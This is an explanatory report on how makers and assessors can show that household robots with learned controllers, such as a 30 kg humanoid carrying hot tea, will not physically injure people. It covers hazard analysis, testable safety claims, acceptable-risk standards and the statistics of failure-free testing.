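# Verifying Before Sale That a Consumer AI Device Will Not Physically Harm People

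## What these devices are and why their safety is hard to show

Robotic vacuums, robotic lawnmowers and other household robots are consumer products that move by themselves among people with no training in working around machines. In a growing share of them, software trained on data, rather than written rule by rule, controls some or all of the movement. These devices can cut, crush, trip or scald people, so their makers need evidence before sale that they will not cause physical harm. Test laboratories and authorities need a way to judge that evidence, and in many countries the law requires makers to assess the risks before sale.

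An *actuator* is a part that turns a command into motion, force or heat, such as a motor, a blade drive or a pump. A *learned controller* is software that chooses the device's movements and is trained on data rather than written rule by rule. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as a moving arm or a full cup of hot liquid. *Risk* combines the severity of a harm with its expected frequency, so a severe hazard, such as a pan of boiling water, can pose a modest risk if it rarely injures anyone. A *safeguard* is a mechanism outside the learned controller that limits, changes or stops its movements. This separation matters because a mechanism that shares the controller's software, or its mistakes about the room, may fail at the same moment as the controller.

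### Kinds of device

How hard it is to gather safety evidence depends mostly on what physical harm the device can do and how much learned software controls its motion.

| Device | Main ways it can injure | What learned software typically does |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic vacuum | Trips people, catches hair, battery fire | Recognises objects and rooms; hand-written rules usually drive the wheels |
| Robotic lawnmower | Cuts feet, hands and small animals | Recognises obstacles and lawn edges; hand-written rules usually steer and run the blade |
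| Robot arm on a counter or wheelchair | Strikes, pinches, drops or spills things | In newer models, chooses the movements of arm and gripper |
| Household humanoid | Everything the arm can do, and also walks into people or falls on them | Chooses most movements of the hands and arms, often of the legs too |

The rows are not ordered by severity. A mower's blade can injure a foot more badly than a light humanoid is likely to injure someone with an empty hand, but the mower's safety is easier to show. Its worst hazard is the blade, which is in a known place and driven by a single actuator, and an engineer can write a rule that stops it whenever someone lifts or tilts the machine. A humanoid's hazard depends on what the robot is holding. An arm swing that is harmless with a towel in the hand can scald a child if the hand is holding a hot drink, and the learned controller determines which of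 the two the robot picks up. A humanoid is also harder to stop safely, because a two-legged robot that loses power falls over with whatever it is carrying, while a mower stays where it is.

Insulin pumps that set their own doses and cars with automated driving also use software to act on people's bodies, but there is a far longer record of evidence about them, from clinical trials and road miles.

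Household humanoids have almost no track record. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, citing the market analysts Counterpoint Research, reports that more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first three quarters of 2026, but theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla had postponed its target for delivering the Optimus humanoid to customers until late 2027.

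### The running example

Every later step uses the example of a 30 kg household robot that carries hot drinks among adults, children and pets. It is based on NEO, a humanoid that the Norwegian-founded company 1X sells for $20,000 or $499 a month. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot weighs 66 lb (30 kg), lifts 154 lb (70 kg) and carries 55 lb (25 kg). It walks at 1.4 metres per second and runs at up to 6.2 metres per second, and its hands can move at up to 8.0 metres per second.

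*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, reports that NEO was made about half the weight of competing robots to protect children and pets. The energy it can deliver in a collision also grows with the square of its speed, so the 30 kg robot carries roughly twenty times as much energy at its top running speed as at its walking speed. Its safety indoors therefore depends a good deal on whatever keeps it at a walk.

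1X has also wrapped the body in a soft polymer lattice and covered the joints so that they cannot pinch a finger. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) describes the hands it intends to ship on every unit. Motors in the forearm pull tendons that run through the wrist, at gear ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1, low enough that the robot's fingers give way when pushed. The fingers can still press with up to 45 newtons, about the weight of 4.5 kg. 1X lists pouring tea from a kettle among the hands' tasks.

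These are the maker's own figures, and the design features behind them address blows and pinches. A scald depends on how hot the liquid is, how much there is and where it lands, so a robot that stays within every force limit could still scald a toddler by tipping over a mug of hot liquid.

Accounts differ on whether NEO has reached people's homes. Компьютерра ran a Russian headline saying that humanoids "have finally come to apartments", but reported only that 1X had scheduled the first deliveries for 2026. In *NEO Factory* (2026), published on 30 April, 1X promised to ship the first units that year and warned that some buyers would wait longer. Robots then leaving the factory went first to its own staff, for development and for testing in homes. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November. As of early December 2026,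 NEO is most likely in employees' homes, with deliveries to paying customers still promised before the end of the year. Any safety record so far would then come from the manufacturer's own staff, who probably know the robot's weaknesses better than most people do.

People sometimes control NEO's movements. For chores the robot has not learned, owners can book what 1X calls Expert Mode, in which a company employee guides it remotely. Owners can also pilot it through an app and a virtual-reality headset. Компьютерра recounts a press test in which a 1X operator controlled every action as NEO loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table and fetched water for the *Wall Street Journal*'s Joanna Stern. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, promised that the robot would open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day, but OODA Loop's *1X NEO* noted that the company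 had not specified which functions would work fully autonomously at launch. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that the hardware still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

A thousand hours without incident under a skilled operator provide little evidence about how safely a robot's learned controller behaves. Human operation also brings different hazards, such as delayed video or a blind spot beside the robot's knee. Test records therefore have to state who or what was in control during each hour.

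### From camera image to motor current

Suppose someone on the sofa asks the robot for the mug of tea on the kitchen counter. Microphones pick up the request, and language software turns it into a task. Cameras film the scene (NEO has two, each rated at 90 images a second). A *vision-language-action model*, a learned controller that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements, then produces a short series of targets for where the hand should be over the next second or so and how far the fingers should close. 1X calls its model for chores Redwood. In January 2026 the company added a "World Model", which is trained first on internet video and then on robot data, and is meant to handle objects and rooms the robot has never encountered (1X, 2026).

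Below this point the software is usually more conventional. Many times a second, a control program compares each joint's target with its measured position and computes the torque needed to close the gap. Motor electronics convert that torque into a current, which drives the motor. The motor pulls a tendon, and the fingers close around the handle. Sensors measure the new position and the pressure on the skin, the cameras take another picture, and the loop starts again. Makers differ in how much of this lower-level control is learned. In many legged robots, the learned part also handles balance.

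Engineers can place a fixed limit at almost any stage after the learned model. Software can reduce any motion command that would move the hand faster than a set speed while it holds a cup. The motor electronics can cap the current, and therefore the torque, regardless of the model's output. A separate circuit can disconnect the motors. The physical design can also limit harm, since a weak motor cannot push hard and a mug with a lid spills less.

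A limit placed close to the motor depends very little on the robot's picture of the room, and for the same reason it cannot take the room into account. A cap on motor current works in the dark, but it applies equally to a stiff door handle and a child's wrist, and it must be higher the more the robot has to lift. Limits further from the motor can be more selective, but they are also more fragile. Oitzman (2025), in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, reported that 1X promises "no go" zones, parts of the home that the robot will never enter. The company offers them for privacy, but they could also keep a robot out of a nursery. The rule is fixed, but it works only while the robot's estimate of its own position is correct. If learned software makes that estimate, its errors could let the robot into the zone.

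1X says the robot's onboard computer runs AI for "safety-critical functions" as well as for perception and reasoning, which raises a similar doubt. This may mean only that the robot does not have to wait for a remote data centre. An assessor would still want to know which safeguards keep working when the computer freezes or makes an error.

### Why a learned controller resists the usual proof

Engineers can show by ordinary methods that the cut-out in an electric kettle is safe. Its specification is one sentence (switch off when the water boils), it responds only to temperature, and a laboratory can test it across the full range of temperatures it will meet. Developers of conventional control software do the same on a larger scale. They write down what the program must do, then check that it does so through review, testing and sometimes mathematical proof.

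Nobody can write a similarly precise rule for carrying tea through a living room. "Do not spill it on anyone" gives the desired result but not what the robot should do when a dog runs under its feet, a three-year-old reaches for the mug, or a grandparent takes hold of the mug just before the robot's fingers open. Makers train robots on examples largely because they cannot list the rules. The examples then serve as the specification, so in a situation unlike any of them, there is no written standard for judging whether a movement is right or wrong.

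Testing every input is also impossible. One image from one of NEO's cameras has 8.85 million pixels. With 256 brightness levels for each of three colours, the number of possible images has about 64 million digits. Nearly all are noise that no camera will ever record, but nobody knows how to list the ones that real homes produce.

Testers therefore take samples, and the results can surprise them. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reported that humanoids from Figure, a Californian competitor of 1X, completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. A model that Figure had trained without its dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. No one could have predicted that difference by reading the program code. The 56% doesn't measure safety either, because Figure counted completed chores, and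 an unfinished chore may be harmless. But even the best published controllers fail to achieve the intended result more than four times in ten in an unfamiliar home, and when a robot is carrying hot tea, the way it fails can determine whether someone is hurt.

Testers cannot assume that a learned controller will behave similarly in similar conditions, as they can with most physical products. A shelf that holds 50 kg will also hold 49 kg. Since 2013, researchers have repeatedly shown that changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. In a home, low sun through a window, a patterned tablecloth or a differently worded request may be enough to cause an error without any deliberate tampering. Errors can also compound, because each movement changes the next image the controller receives. If the device grips a mug two centimetres too low, the mug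 tilts and looks unlike those in the training data, which makes the next movement less reliable.

### Bounds and assumptions

Testers can still run the robot and count injuries, or prove something narrower. Counting can only put an upper bound on the injury rate. After a thousand hours without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as about one injury every 330 hours, at the customary 95% confidence level. More injury-free hours lower this bound but never bring it to zero. Even a low rate matters once many robots are in use. 1X took orders for 10,000 robots in five days. If each worked for one four-hour battery charge a day, the fleet would run 40,000 hours daily, and a rate of one injury per million hours would mean about one injury every 25 days. The bound also applies only to homes, users and software like those in the test.

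A proof can rule out a harm completely if its assumptions hold. Engineers can show that a hand will never press harder than a given force, provided that the current limiter works, the gears and arm have the dimensions in the drawings, and nothing else adds force. Such proofs are useful because engineers can check each condition separately. Researchers can also prove some properties of neural networks, mostly for small networks and narrowly defined inputs, but they have to state each property in terms of the numbers the network receives. "Slow down when a child is near" has no definition in pixels, so the proof has to assume that a detector finds the child. That detector is itself learned software, so engineers still have to measure how often it misses a child.

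## Stating a safety claim that can be tested

Counting injuries and proving limits both require a definite statement to check. "The robot is harmless" is too vague, because after an accident the maker could always reply that nobody should have used the robot that way. A *safety claim* is a testable statement that a particular harm will not exceed a stated rate under stated conditions. It names the people, animals or objects it protects and the severity of the harm. It also describes the *operating conditions* (the homes, users, tasks and surroundings it applies to) and the misuse the maker can foresee.

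The rate can be per hour or per task. An hourly rate suits collisions, because the robot can walk into someone whenever it moves. Scalds need a rate per delivery, because a robot that carries one mug a day and otherwise folds towels would have a low hourly scald rate even if it often spilled the drink.

### Three claims for a robot that carries tea

A maker can borrow its severity scale from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024), which sets out how national authorities in the EU should grade the risk of a consumer product. The authorities describe how the hazard leads to an injury, estimate the probability of each step over the product's lifetime, and multiply the probabilities. They then look up the result in a grid with four levels of severity.

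| Level | Injury | "Serious" risk if the lifetime probability is above | "Medium" or "low" risk if it is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First aid is normally enough | Never "serious" | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | May need a hospital visit; recovery within six months | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Normally needs a hospital stay; effects last more than six months or are permanent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Could kill, or causes more than about 10% disability | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

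The Commission wrote this grid for authorities dealing with products already on the market, not as a design target, and a "medium" rating does not make a product legal. But a maker can use the grid's numbers for injuries as a starting point.

Suppose the robot works four hours a day for five years and carries one hot drink an hour, or about 7,300 drinks in its lifetime. Level 2 scalds stay out of the "high" band only if their probability over that lifetime is below 1 in 1,000, which is about one scald in 7.3 million deliveries. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 22 million deliveries without such a scald. For level 3, the limit is one scald in 73 million deliveries. Even at the level 2 limit, 10,000 robots would cause about two level 2 scalds a year.

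With those rates, the maker's claims might look like this:

| | Scald | Collision | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | Everyone in the home, with a separate count for children under five | Everyone in the home, with a separate count for people over 70 | Everyone in the home, with a separate count for children under five |
| Harm | Level 2 or worse, from a drink the robot has handled | Level 2 or worse, from a blow or from tripping over the robot | Level 3 or worse, from the robot toppling onto someone |
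| Highest rate | 1 in 7.3 million deliveries | 1 in 7.3 million hours | 1 in 73 million hours |
| Operating conditions | One lidded mug, up to 300 ml and 85 °C | Indoors, at walking speed, in light or darkness | Hard floors, rugs and thresholds, but no stairs |
| Foreseeable misuse | The owner leaves the lid off; a child grabs the mug | A child plays chase with the robot | A child climbs on the robot or pushes it |

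A complete set would add level 3 and 4 claims for scalds and collisions, and a level 4 claim for falls. Harm to a dog or cat needs separate claims because the Commission's health levels describe injuries to people.

The operating conditions stated in a claim can make it much easier to support. According to *Impact of Very Hot Drink Consumption Habits, Age, and Sex*, cafés and restaurants often serve hot drinks at about 71 to 85 °C. A maker who limited the claim to drinks below 60 °C would reduce the hazard the claim has to cover, but would exclude most fresh tea. The volume spilled also affects the hazard. Log (2017) calculated in *Modeling Skin Injury from Hot Spills on Clothing* that a spill just large enough to wet the fabric starts to cause partial-thickness burns at about 80 to 85 °C, and that larger spills cause worse burns at lower temperatures.

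Someone also has to keep the robot within the conditions its safety claim covers. Koopman and Widen point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that safety engineers have usually left this to a human operator, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. An autonomous machine has to recognise the limits itself and respond safely when a sudden change pushes it outside them. But a robot with ordinary cameras cannot reliably tell tea at 60 °C from tea at 90 °C. If neither the robot nor a typical owner will check a condition, the maker should treat breaches of it as foreseeable misuse and count the resulting injuries.

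### Finding the hazards

A maker can only write claims about hazards that someone has thought of, so it usually starts with the risk assessment in ISO 12100, the general international standard for machinery safety. The team first sets the machine's limits, which cover what it is for, who will use it, in what space and for how long. It lists the hazards in each phase of the machine's life, then estimates each risk from the severity of the harm, people's exposure, the likelihood of a hazardous event and the chance of avoiding injury. If a risk is too high, the team changes the design first, adds safeguards second and relies on warnings last. For the tea robot, that means a smaller mug with a lid, then a speed limit while the hand holds the mug, and only then a warning about toddlers in the manual. The team then repeats the assessment.

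*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) criticises the procedure as too generic for the problems of robots. In a factory, the team can at least walk around the space where the machine will stand, but for a robot that will enter thousands of unfamiliar homes, the list of hazards depends on what the team imagines.

More systematic prompts do not necessarily solve this. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes six sessions in which a team analysed a proposed robot waiter that would fetch drinks. The team went through the robot's tasks with standard guidewords such as "omission", "late" and "subtle", asking how each step could go wrong. This helped them identify a good range of internal faults, such as a gripper that fails to hold a cup firmly. But the guidewords did not prompt them to ask what else might be in the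 room, although the harm from a collision depends largely on whether the robot hits a chair or a child. The team had also assumed that every drink would come in a bottle or a lidded cup and that hot drinks would need no special handling, which excluded much of the scald hazard before the analysis began.

In *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2021), the same researchers, Harper and Caleb-Solly, then proposed a method that starts from the system's surroundings. In a café, for example, it should catch holes in the floor, children who are not customers, pets and guide dogs. The researchers concede that nobody has shown the method's guidewords to be complete. A maker that overlooks a hazard will underestimate the total risk, however carefully it measures the rates of the others.

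Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, looks for unsafe control instead of broken parts. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) divides it into four steps, which for the tea robot might go as follows:

1. The analysts name the loss they want to prevent (a scalded person) and the hazardous state that leads to it (an unsupported mug of hot tea near someone).
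2. They draw the control structure. The owner instructs the robot, the learned controller commands the hand, and sensors send back its position and grip.
3. They ask when each command would be unsafe. "Open the fingers" is unsafe if it comes before the grandparent has a firm hold, if it never comes while the grandparent is pulling, or if the fingers open halfway and stop.
4. They look for causes. The grandparent may have touched the mug only to steady it, while the controller treated the touch as a grip.

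In that last case, every part works as designed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) cites such interactions between working components as the main reason to use STPA. STPA also covers people's mistakes, and *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) applies it to user errors when an assistive robot hands over medicine.

STPA examines only the commands and feedback that the analysts have drawn, so it will leave out a cat asleep on the rug unless someone adds it. It also depends on comparing the controller's internal model of its surroundings with the actual surroundings, which is difficult for learned controllers because engineers cannot simply read that model out of a neural network. STPA produces scenarios and design requirements, but it does not estimate how often those scenarios will occur.

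ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses harm that arises when nothing has broken. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains the two kinds of shortcoming that can lead to such harm. The specification may be incomplete, for example if nobody wrote down that the robot should not leave a mug within a toddler's reach. Or the technology may not perform well enough, as when a depth camera fails to detect a glass table. Either shortcoming can stay harmless until a *triggering condition* occurs, such as a toddler walking up to the table. Teams search for these conditions and reduce the number of unknown dangerous scenarios until they judge the remaining risk reasonable. The standard names STPA as one way to search, as *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) notes.

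Koopman and Widen object that the standard presumes developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. That is doubtful even for roads, which have lanes, signs and a highway code. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to list all the common-sense rules a home robot would need, such as not giving a one-year-old an uncut blueberry or leaving a blanket on a space heater. They add that the harm may come long after the mistake. *Burns in Early Childhood* lists children pulling containers towards themselves as a common cause of scalds. If a robot leaves tea at the edge of a table, a child may not reach for the mug until ten minutes after the robot has completed its delivery.

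For these reasons a maker probably needs all three methods, along with visits to real homes, and should still expect to have missed something.

### Protection when the task fails

In an October 2026 position paper, *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, address the hazards that nobody listed. They use *open-world safety* to mean that a robot should keep to its stated safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, even when it cannot finish the task.

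The main example is a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot has identified both objects and plans a path that keeps its arm well clear of the pitcher, and the path passes a collision check. When the robot lifts the lamp, the cord tightens and pulls the pitcher over the edge without the robot touching it. The software correctly enforced a rule about the distance between the arm and the pitcher, but the requirement was to keep the pitcher from falling.

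Tsai and colleagues distinguish two ways to lose protection. The robot may be applying the wrong constraint for the situation, as with the cord. Or it may have the right constraint but no longer be able to satisfy it, for example because it detected a person too late to stop without spilling tea on them.

Interruptions can make a robot unsafe. If a robot notices a cord and puts off moving a lamp, and then someone calls it away, it may forget the cord by the time it returns, or rely on an approval it computed before a pitcher moved. If a new request arrives while the robot is holding a hot drink, it should put the drink somewhere safe first. Tsai and colleagues use the term *safe non-completion* for cases where the task fails but the protection holds. They would score these cases separately from needless refusals, because otherwise a robot that never picked up a mug would get the best safety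 score.

The paper reports no new experiments. Its household scenarios are thought experiments, and it proposes mechanisms for future research, so it cannot show how often robots make these mistakes or whether the remedies work. It also assumes that the robot has enough information, time and control to act safely, which is doubtful when a toddler lunges for a mug.

Some of the earlier experiments it cites support the concern. In one, a fixed robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the arm's software accounted for the water's motion, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. A robot that stops as fast as it can to meet its collision claim may therefore spill hot liquid and fail to meet its scald claim.

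"Safe in unseen situations" can improve the claims a maker already has, but it cannot serve as a claim by itself because it has no rate. The scald claim, for example, should cover every mug the robot picks up, from first contact until the mug is somewhere stable and out of a child's reach, whether or not the delivery succeeds. Tsai and colleagues also suggest a useful paired test, which changes only the route of the cord, keeps the request, the lamp and the pitcher the same, and checks whether the robot behaves differently.

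### How much harm is acceptable

The rates in the table above came from the Commission's grid, but a maker could justify others. A common standard is that the robot should cause no more harm than a person doing the same chore. People already burn each other by spilling tea, so keeping a safer robot off the market would lead to some avoidable burns. The car industry calls this standard a *positive risk balance*, and according to Koopman and Widen it is the main criterion the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise have used in public.

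A testable safety claim requires a baseline, and the available figures are rough. *A web-based prospective cohort study of home, leisure, school and sports injuries* (Rojas Castro, Orriols and colleagues, 2021) followed 8,640 French volunteers for up to five years and adjusted the results to France's age and sex distribution.

| Injuries in the French study | Per 1,000 people per year |
|---|---|
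| All home, leisure, school and sports injuries | 85.0 |
| The same, children under 15 | 109.1 |
| The same, people aged 70 and over | 123.7 |
| Needing emergency or hospital care | 26.7 |
| While walking in the house | 5.2 |
| While cooking | 5.0 |
| From heat, in any activity | 3.1 |

The volunteers were not representative of France. *Epidemiological Risk Analysis of Home Injuries in Italy (1999–2006)* (Ferrante, Marinaccio and Iavicoli, 2014) reports a national survey that covered only home injuries and found about 52 per 1,000 people per year, with 32 per 1,000 men and 72 per 1,000 women.

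None of these studies counted how many drinks people carried, but the French study allows a rough upper limit on how often they injure someone. If each person carries two hot drinks a day, and every heat injury in that study came from carrying one, people would injure someone about once in 235,000 drinks. The true rate must be lower, since stoves, irons and ovens also burn people. A robot that matched this upper limit would still have about a 3% chance of burning someone over its 7,300 deliveries. If those burns were level 2, the risk would count as serious on the Commission's grid. A robot that is no worse than a person can therefore fall well short of the standard authorities apply to products.

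A maker could instead promise that its device will do no more harm than existing appliances. This seems fair, since households already accept the risks of kettles and lawnmowers, but it is hard to choose a suitable appliance for comparison. A kettle can cause terrible scalds, but it stays on the counter, and parents can learn to push it to the back. A device that moves could carry boiling water towards a child. Injury records also tend to count patients rather than hours of use, so they rarely give a rate that a maker could match.

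The third standard, *absence of unreasonable risk*, comes from the car-safety standard ISO 26262, which defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Under this standard, a specific behaviour can be unacceptable even if the product's overall safety record is good. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian, stopped, lost track of the person and then dragged them while pulling over. US regulators can order a recall over a pattern of such incidents without calculating whether the cars are safer on balance. The weakness of the definition is that it contains no number, so the maker and the assessor are left to argue about what is reasonable.

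British law has a related test, which requires a maker to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Harper and Caleb-Solly favour it for autonomous systems because the numerical evidence is so weak, though they admit that the remaining risk could still be too high.

Averages can also hide harm that has moved from one group to another. Suppose that in a group of homes, hot tea scalds adults nine times a year and toddlers once. A robot that reduced the adults' scalds to three but raised the toddlers' to four would cut the total from ten to seven and pass a test based on the average. Koopman and Widen report something similar for robotaxis in San Francisco, where 11 of the 74 incidents the fire department reported were around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district.

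Separate claims for children and older people expose such a shift. But children and people over 70 already have the highest injury rates in the French study, so a claim of "no worse than now" for each group would allow the robot to hurt them most often. Fixed limits like those in the Commission's grid avoid this for severe injuries, provided that the maker applies them to each group and adds up the different ways of causing the same injury. Without adding them up, the maker could divide one large scald risk into ten scenarios that each look small. Even then, a low estimated rate may not be enough in Europe, because authorities may presume a serious risk when a level 3 or 4 injury is probable and users cannot reasonably protect themselves. This could apply to toddlers, who cannot be expected to keep away from a mug.

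## Working out how many hours of testing a claim needs

Counting injuries can support a safety claim only if the test is long enough. *Failure-free testing* is operation in which no harmful event occurred. The calculation that turns failure-free testing into a bound on the harm rate is the same for every claim, so the example here is a round figure of at most one harmful event per million hours. That limit is about seven times higher than the one in the tea robot's collision claim.

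### From clean hours to a rate

Suppose the robot harms someone with probability p in any given hour. One hour passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and n hours in a row do so with probability (1 − p)^n. A long clean run is therefore hard to reconcile with a high p. For 95% confidence, testers need enough hours to bring this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

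The shortcut works because ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a rate of one event per million hours, n is 3.0 million hours. Solving the same rule for p gives the *confidence bound*, the highest rate that the results do not rule out. After n hours without an event, the bound is 3/n.

A test fleet of 100 robots running 8 hours a day collects 292,000 hours a year, so it needs 10.3 years to complete the required hours. If the robots hurt someone once during the test, the testers must add the probability of exactly one event to the probability of none, which increases the number of hours required.

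| Harmful events during the test | Hours needed to support one per million hours | Years for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 million | 10.3 |
| 1 | 4.74 million | 16.2 |
| 2 | 6.30 million | 21.6 |
| 3 | 7.75 million | 26.6 |

The 95% means that a robot worse than the claim has at most a 5% chance of passing, not that a robot that passed has a 95% chance of being good enough. Robots that are safer than the claim also fail often. One that is twice as safe has only a 22% chance of completing 3.0 million hours without an event, and even one that is ten times as safe has a 26% chance of failing.

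The maker also has to set the rules for passing before the test starts. It might plan for 3.0 million hours without an injury, see one injury, and then extend the test to 4.74 million hours. That gives a robot exactly at the limit a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. An assessor who sees only the final total cannot detect the extension, so the test plan needs to be dated.

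### What engineers found for aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before household robots. Some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once per billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement prompted them to write *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). The 1993 paper considers an observer who knows nothing about a system beforehand and then watches it run for some time without failure. That observer should give the system even odds of running for the same time again without failure. By the paper's formula, a robot that had run for 1,000 hours without failure would have a 12% chance of lasting another 7,300 hours, the tea robot's working life, without one.

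In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli called failure rates below one per 10 million hours "ultrareliable" and concluded that nobody could measure them by testing. The tea robot's limit of one level 2 collision per 7.3 million hours is just above that threshold, and its limit of one level 3 fall per 73 million hours is well below it.

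Finding and fixing faults during the test does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure data from a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Developers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend for six experimental programs. Finding just the last fault that kept each program from meeting the aircraft target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

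*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, brought the argument to a wider public by applying the failure-free formula to the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that autonomous cars were no deadlier than that rate, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

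That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, because an estimate that precise needs about 96 deaths. Likewise, if a household robot hurts someone once per million hours, measuring that rate equally precisely would take 96 million hours of testing.

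Less severe outcomes need much less testing. American drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could support a claim about either. The amount of testing needed depends on how rare the harm is, and little on the technology.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but acknowledges how hard it is to show ultra-high reliability that way.

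### Counting what is known before the test

The 3/p rule does not account for anything the maker knew before the first test hour. For the same claim, it requires as many test hours for a robot with a carefully verified speed limiter as for one with none. Bayesian inference can account for such knowledge. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible harm rate, and updates it with the test results.

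Nobody can honestly specify a whole curve of probabilities for a new robot. An assessor who picks a mathematically convenient curve adds assumptions that no evidence supports, and when the test produces no events, the conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version of *conservative Bayesian inference* that needs only one limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is no higher than this goal". The assessor then uses the result from the least favourable of all the priors consistent with that statement.

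When no harmful event occurs, the least favourable prior has a simple form. Take the claim of one event per million hours, and suppose that the engineers aimed for one per 10 million and are 90% confident of having achieved it. The prior then puts:

- 90% of the probability on a robot that only just meets the goal, at one event per 10 million hours
- 10% on a robot that only just breaks the claim, at a shade over one per million hours, because that is the unacceptable robot most likely to pass the test

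After 0.83 million hours, the good robot has a 92% chance of a clean record and the bad one a 44% chance. Weighting these by the prior gives 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828 for the good robot and 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044 for the bad one. The good robot's share of the total is 95%, so the assessor can stop. In general, for a claimed rate p, a stricter goal g and a prior confidence θ in the goal, 95% posterior confidence takes

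n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − g)

| Prior confidence in one event per 10 million hours | Clean hours needed for one per million | Years for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million | 19.6 |
| 50% | 3.3 million | 11.2 |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 5.9 |
| 90% | 0.83 million | 2.8 |
| 95% | None | 0 |

The method requires more hours than the 3/p rule when prior confidence is below about 56%. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. With 90% prior confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, the required 275 million miles fell to 69 million, but with 10% confidence they rose to 476 million. The method also can't support a rate lower than the goal, however long the test runs, because the assessor has not said how likely lower rates are.

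The last row of the table shows that an assessor who is already 95% confident that the robot meets the stricter goal needs no test to be 95% confident of the looser claim. The closer the prior confidence is to 95%, the more the conclusion depends on whatever justified that confidence rather than on testing.

Strong prior confidence also means that an accident adds more to the required testing. The method needs a floor, the lowest rate of harmful events such a robot could plausibly have, say one per billion hours. With 90% prior confidence, a single harmful event then raises the requirement from 0.83 million hours to about 7.7 million, or 26 years for the fleet, compared with 16.2 years in the classical calculation. After an event, the least favourable prior assumes that a good robot would be at the floor, where even one event is very unlikely, so the event is strong evidence that the robot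 is bad.

### What could justify 90% confidence

Zhao and colleagues suggest finding what fraction of similar earlier systems that passed similar checks proved as safe as intended after long use. The assessor would then lower that fraction somewhat to allow for doubts about the data.

Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of record. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90%. But each of those eight products would need about 30 million hours of use without an event to show that it had achieved one event per 10 million hours. The products would also have to resemble the new robot, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. No maker of household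 humanoids has even one such product.

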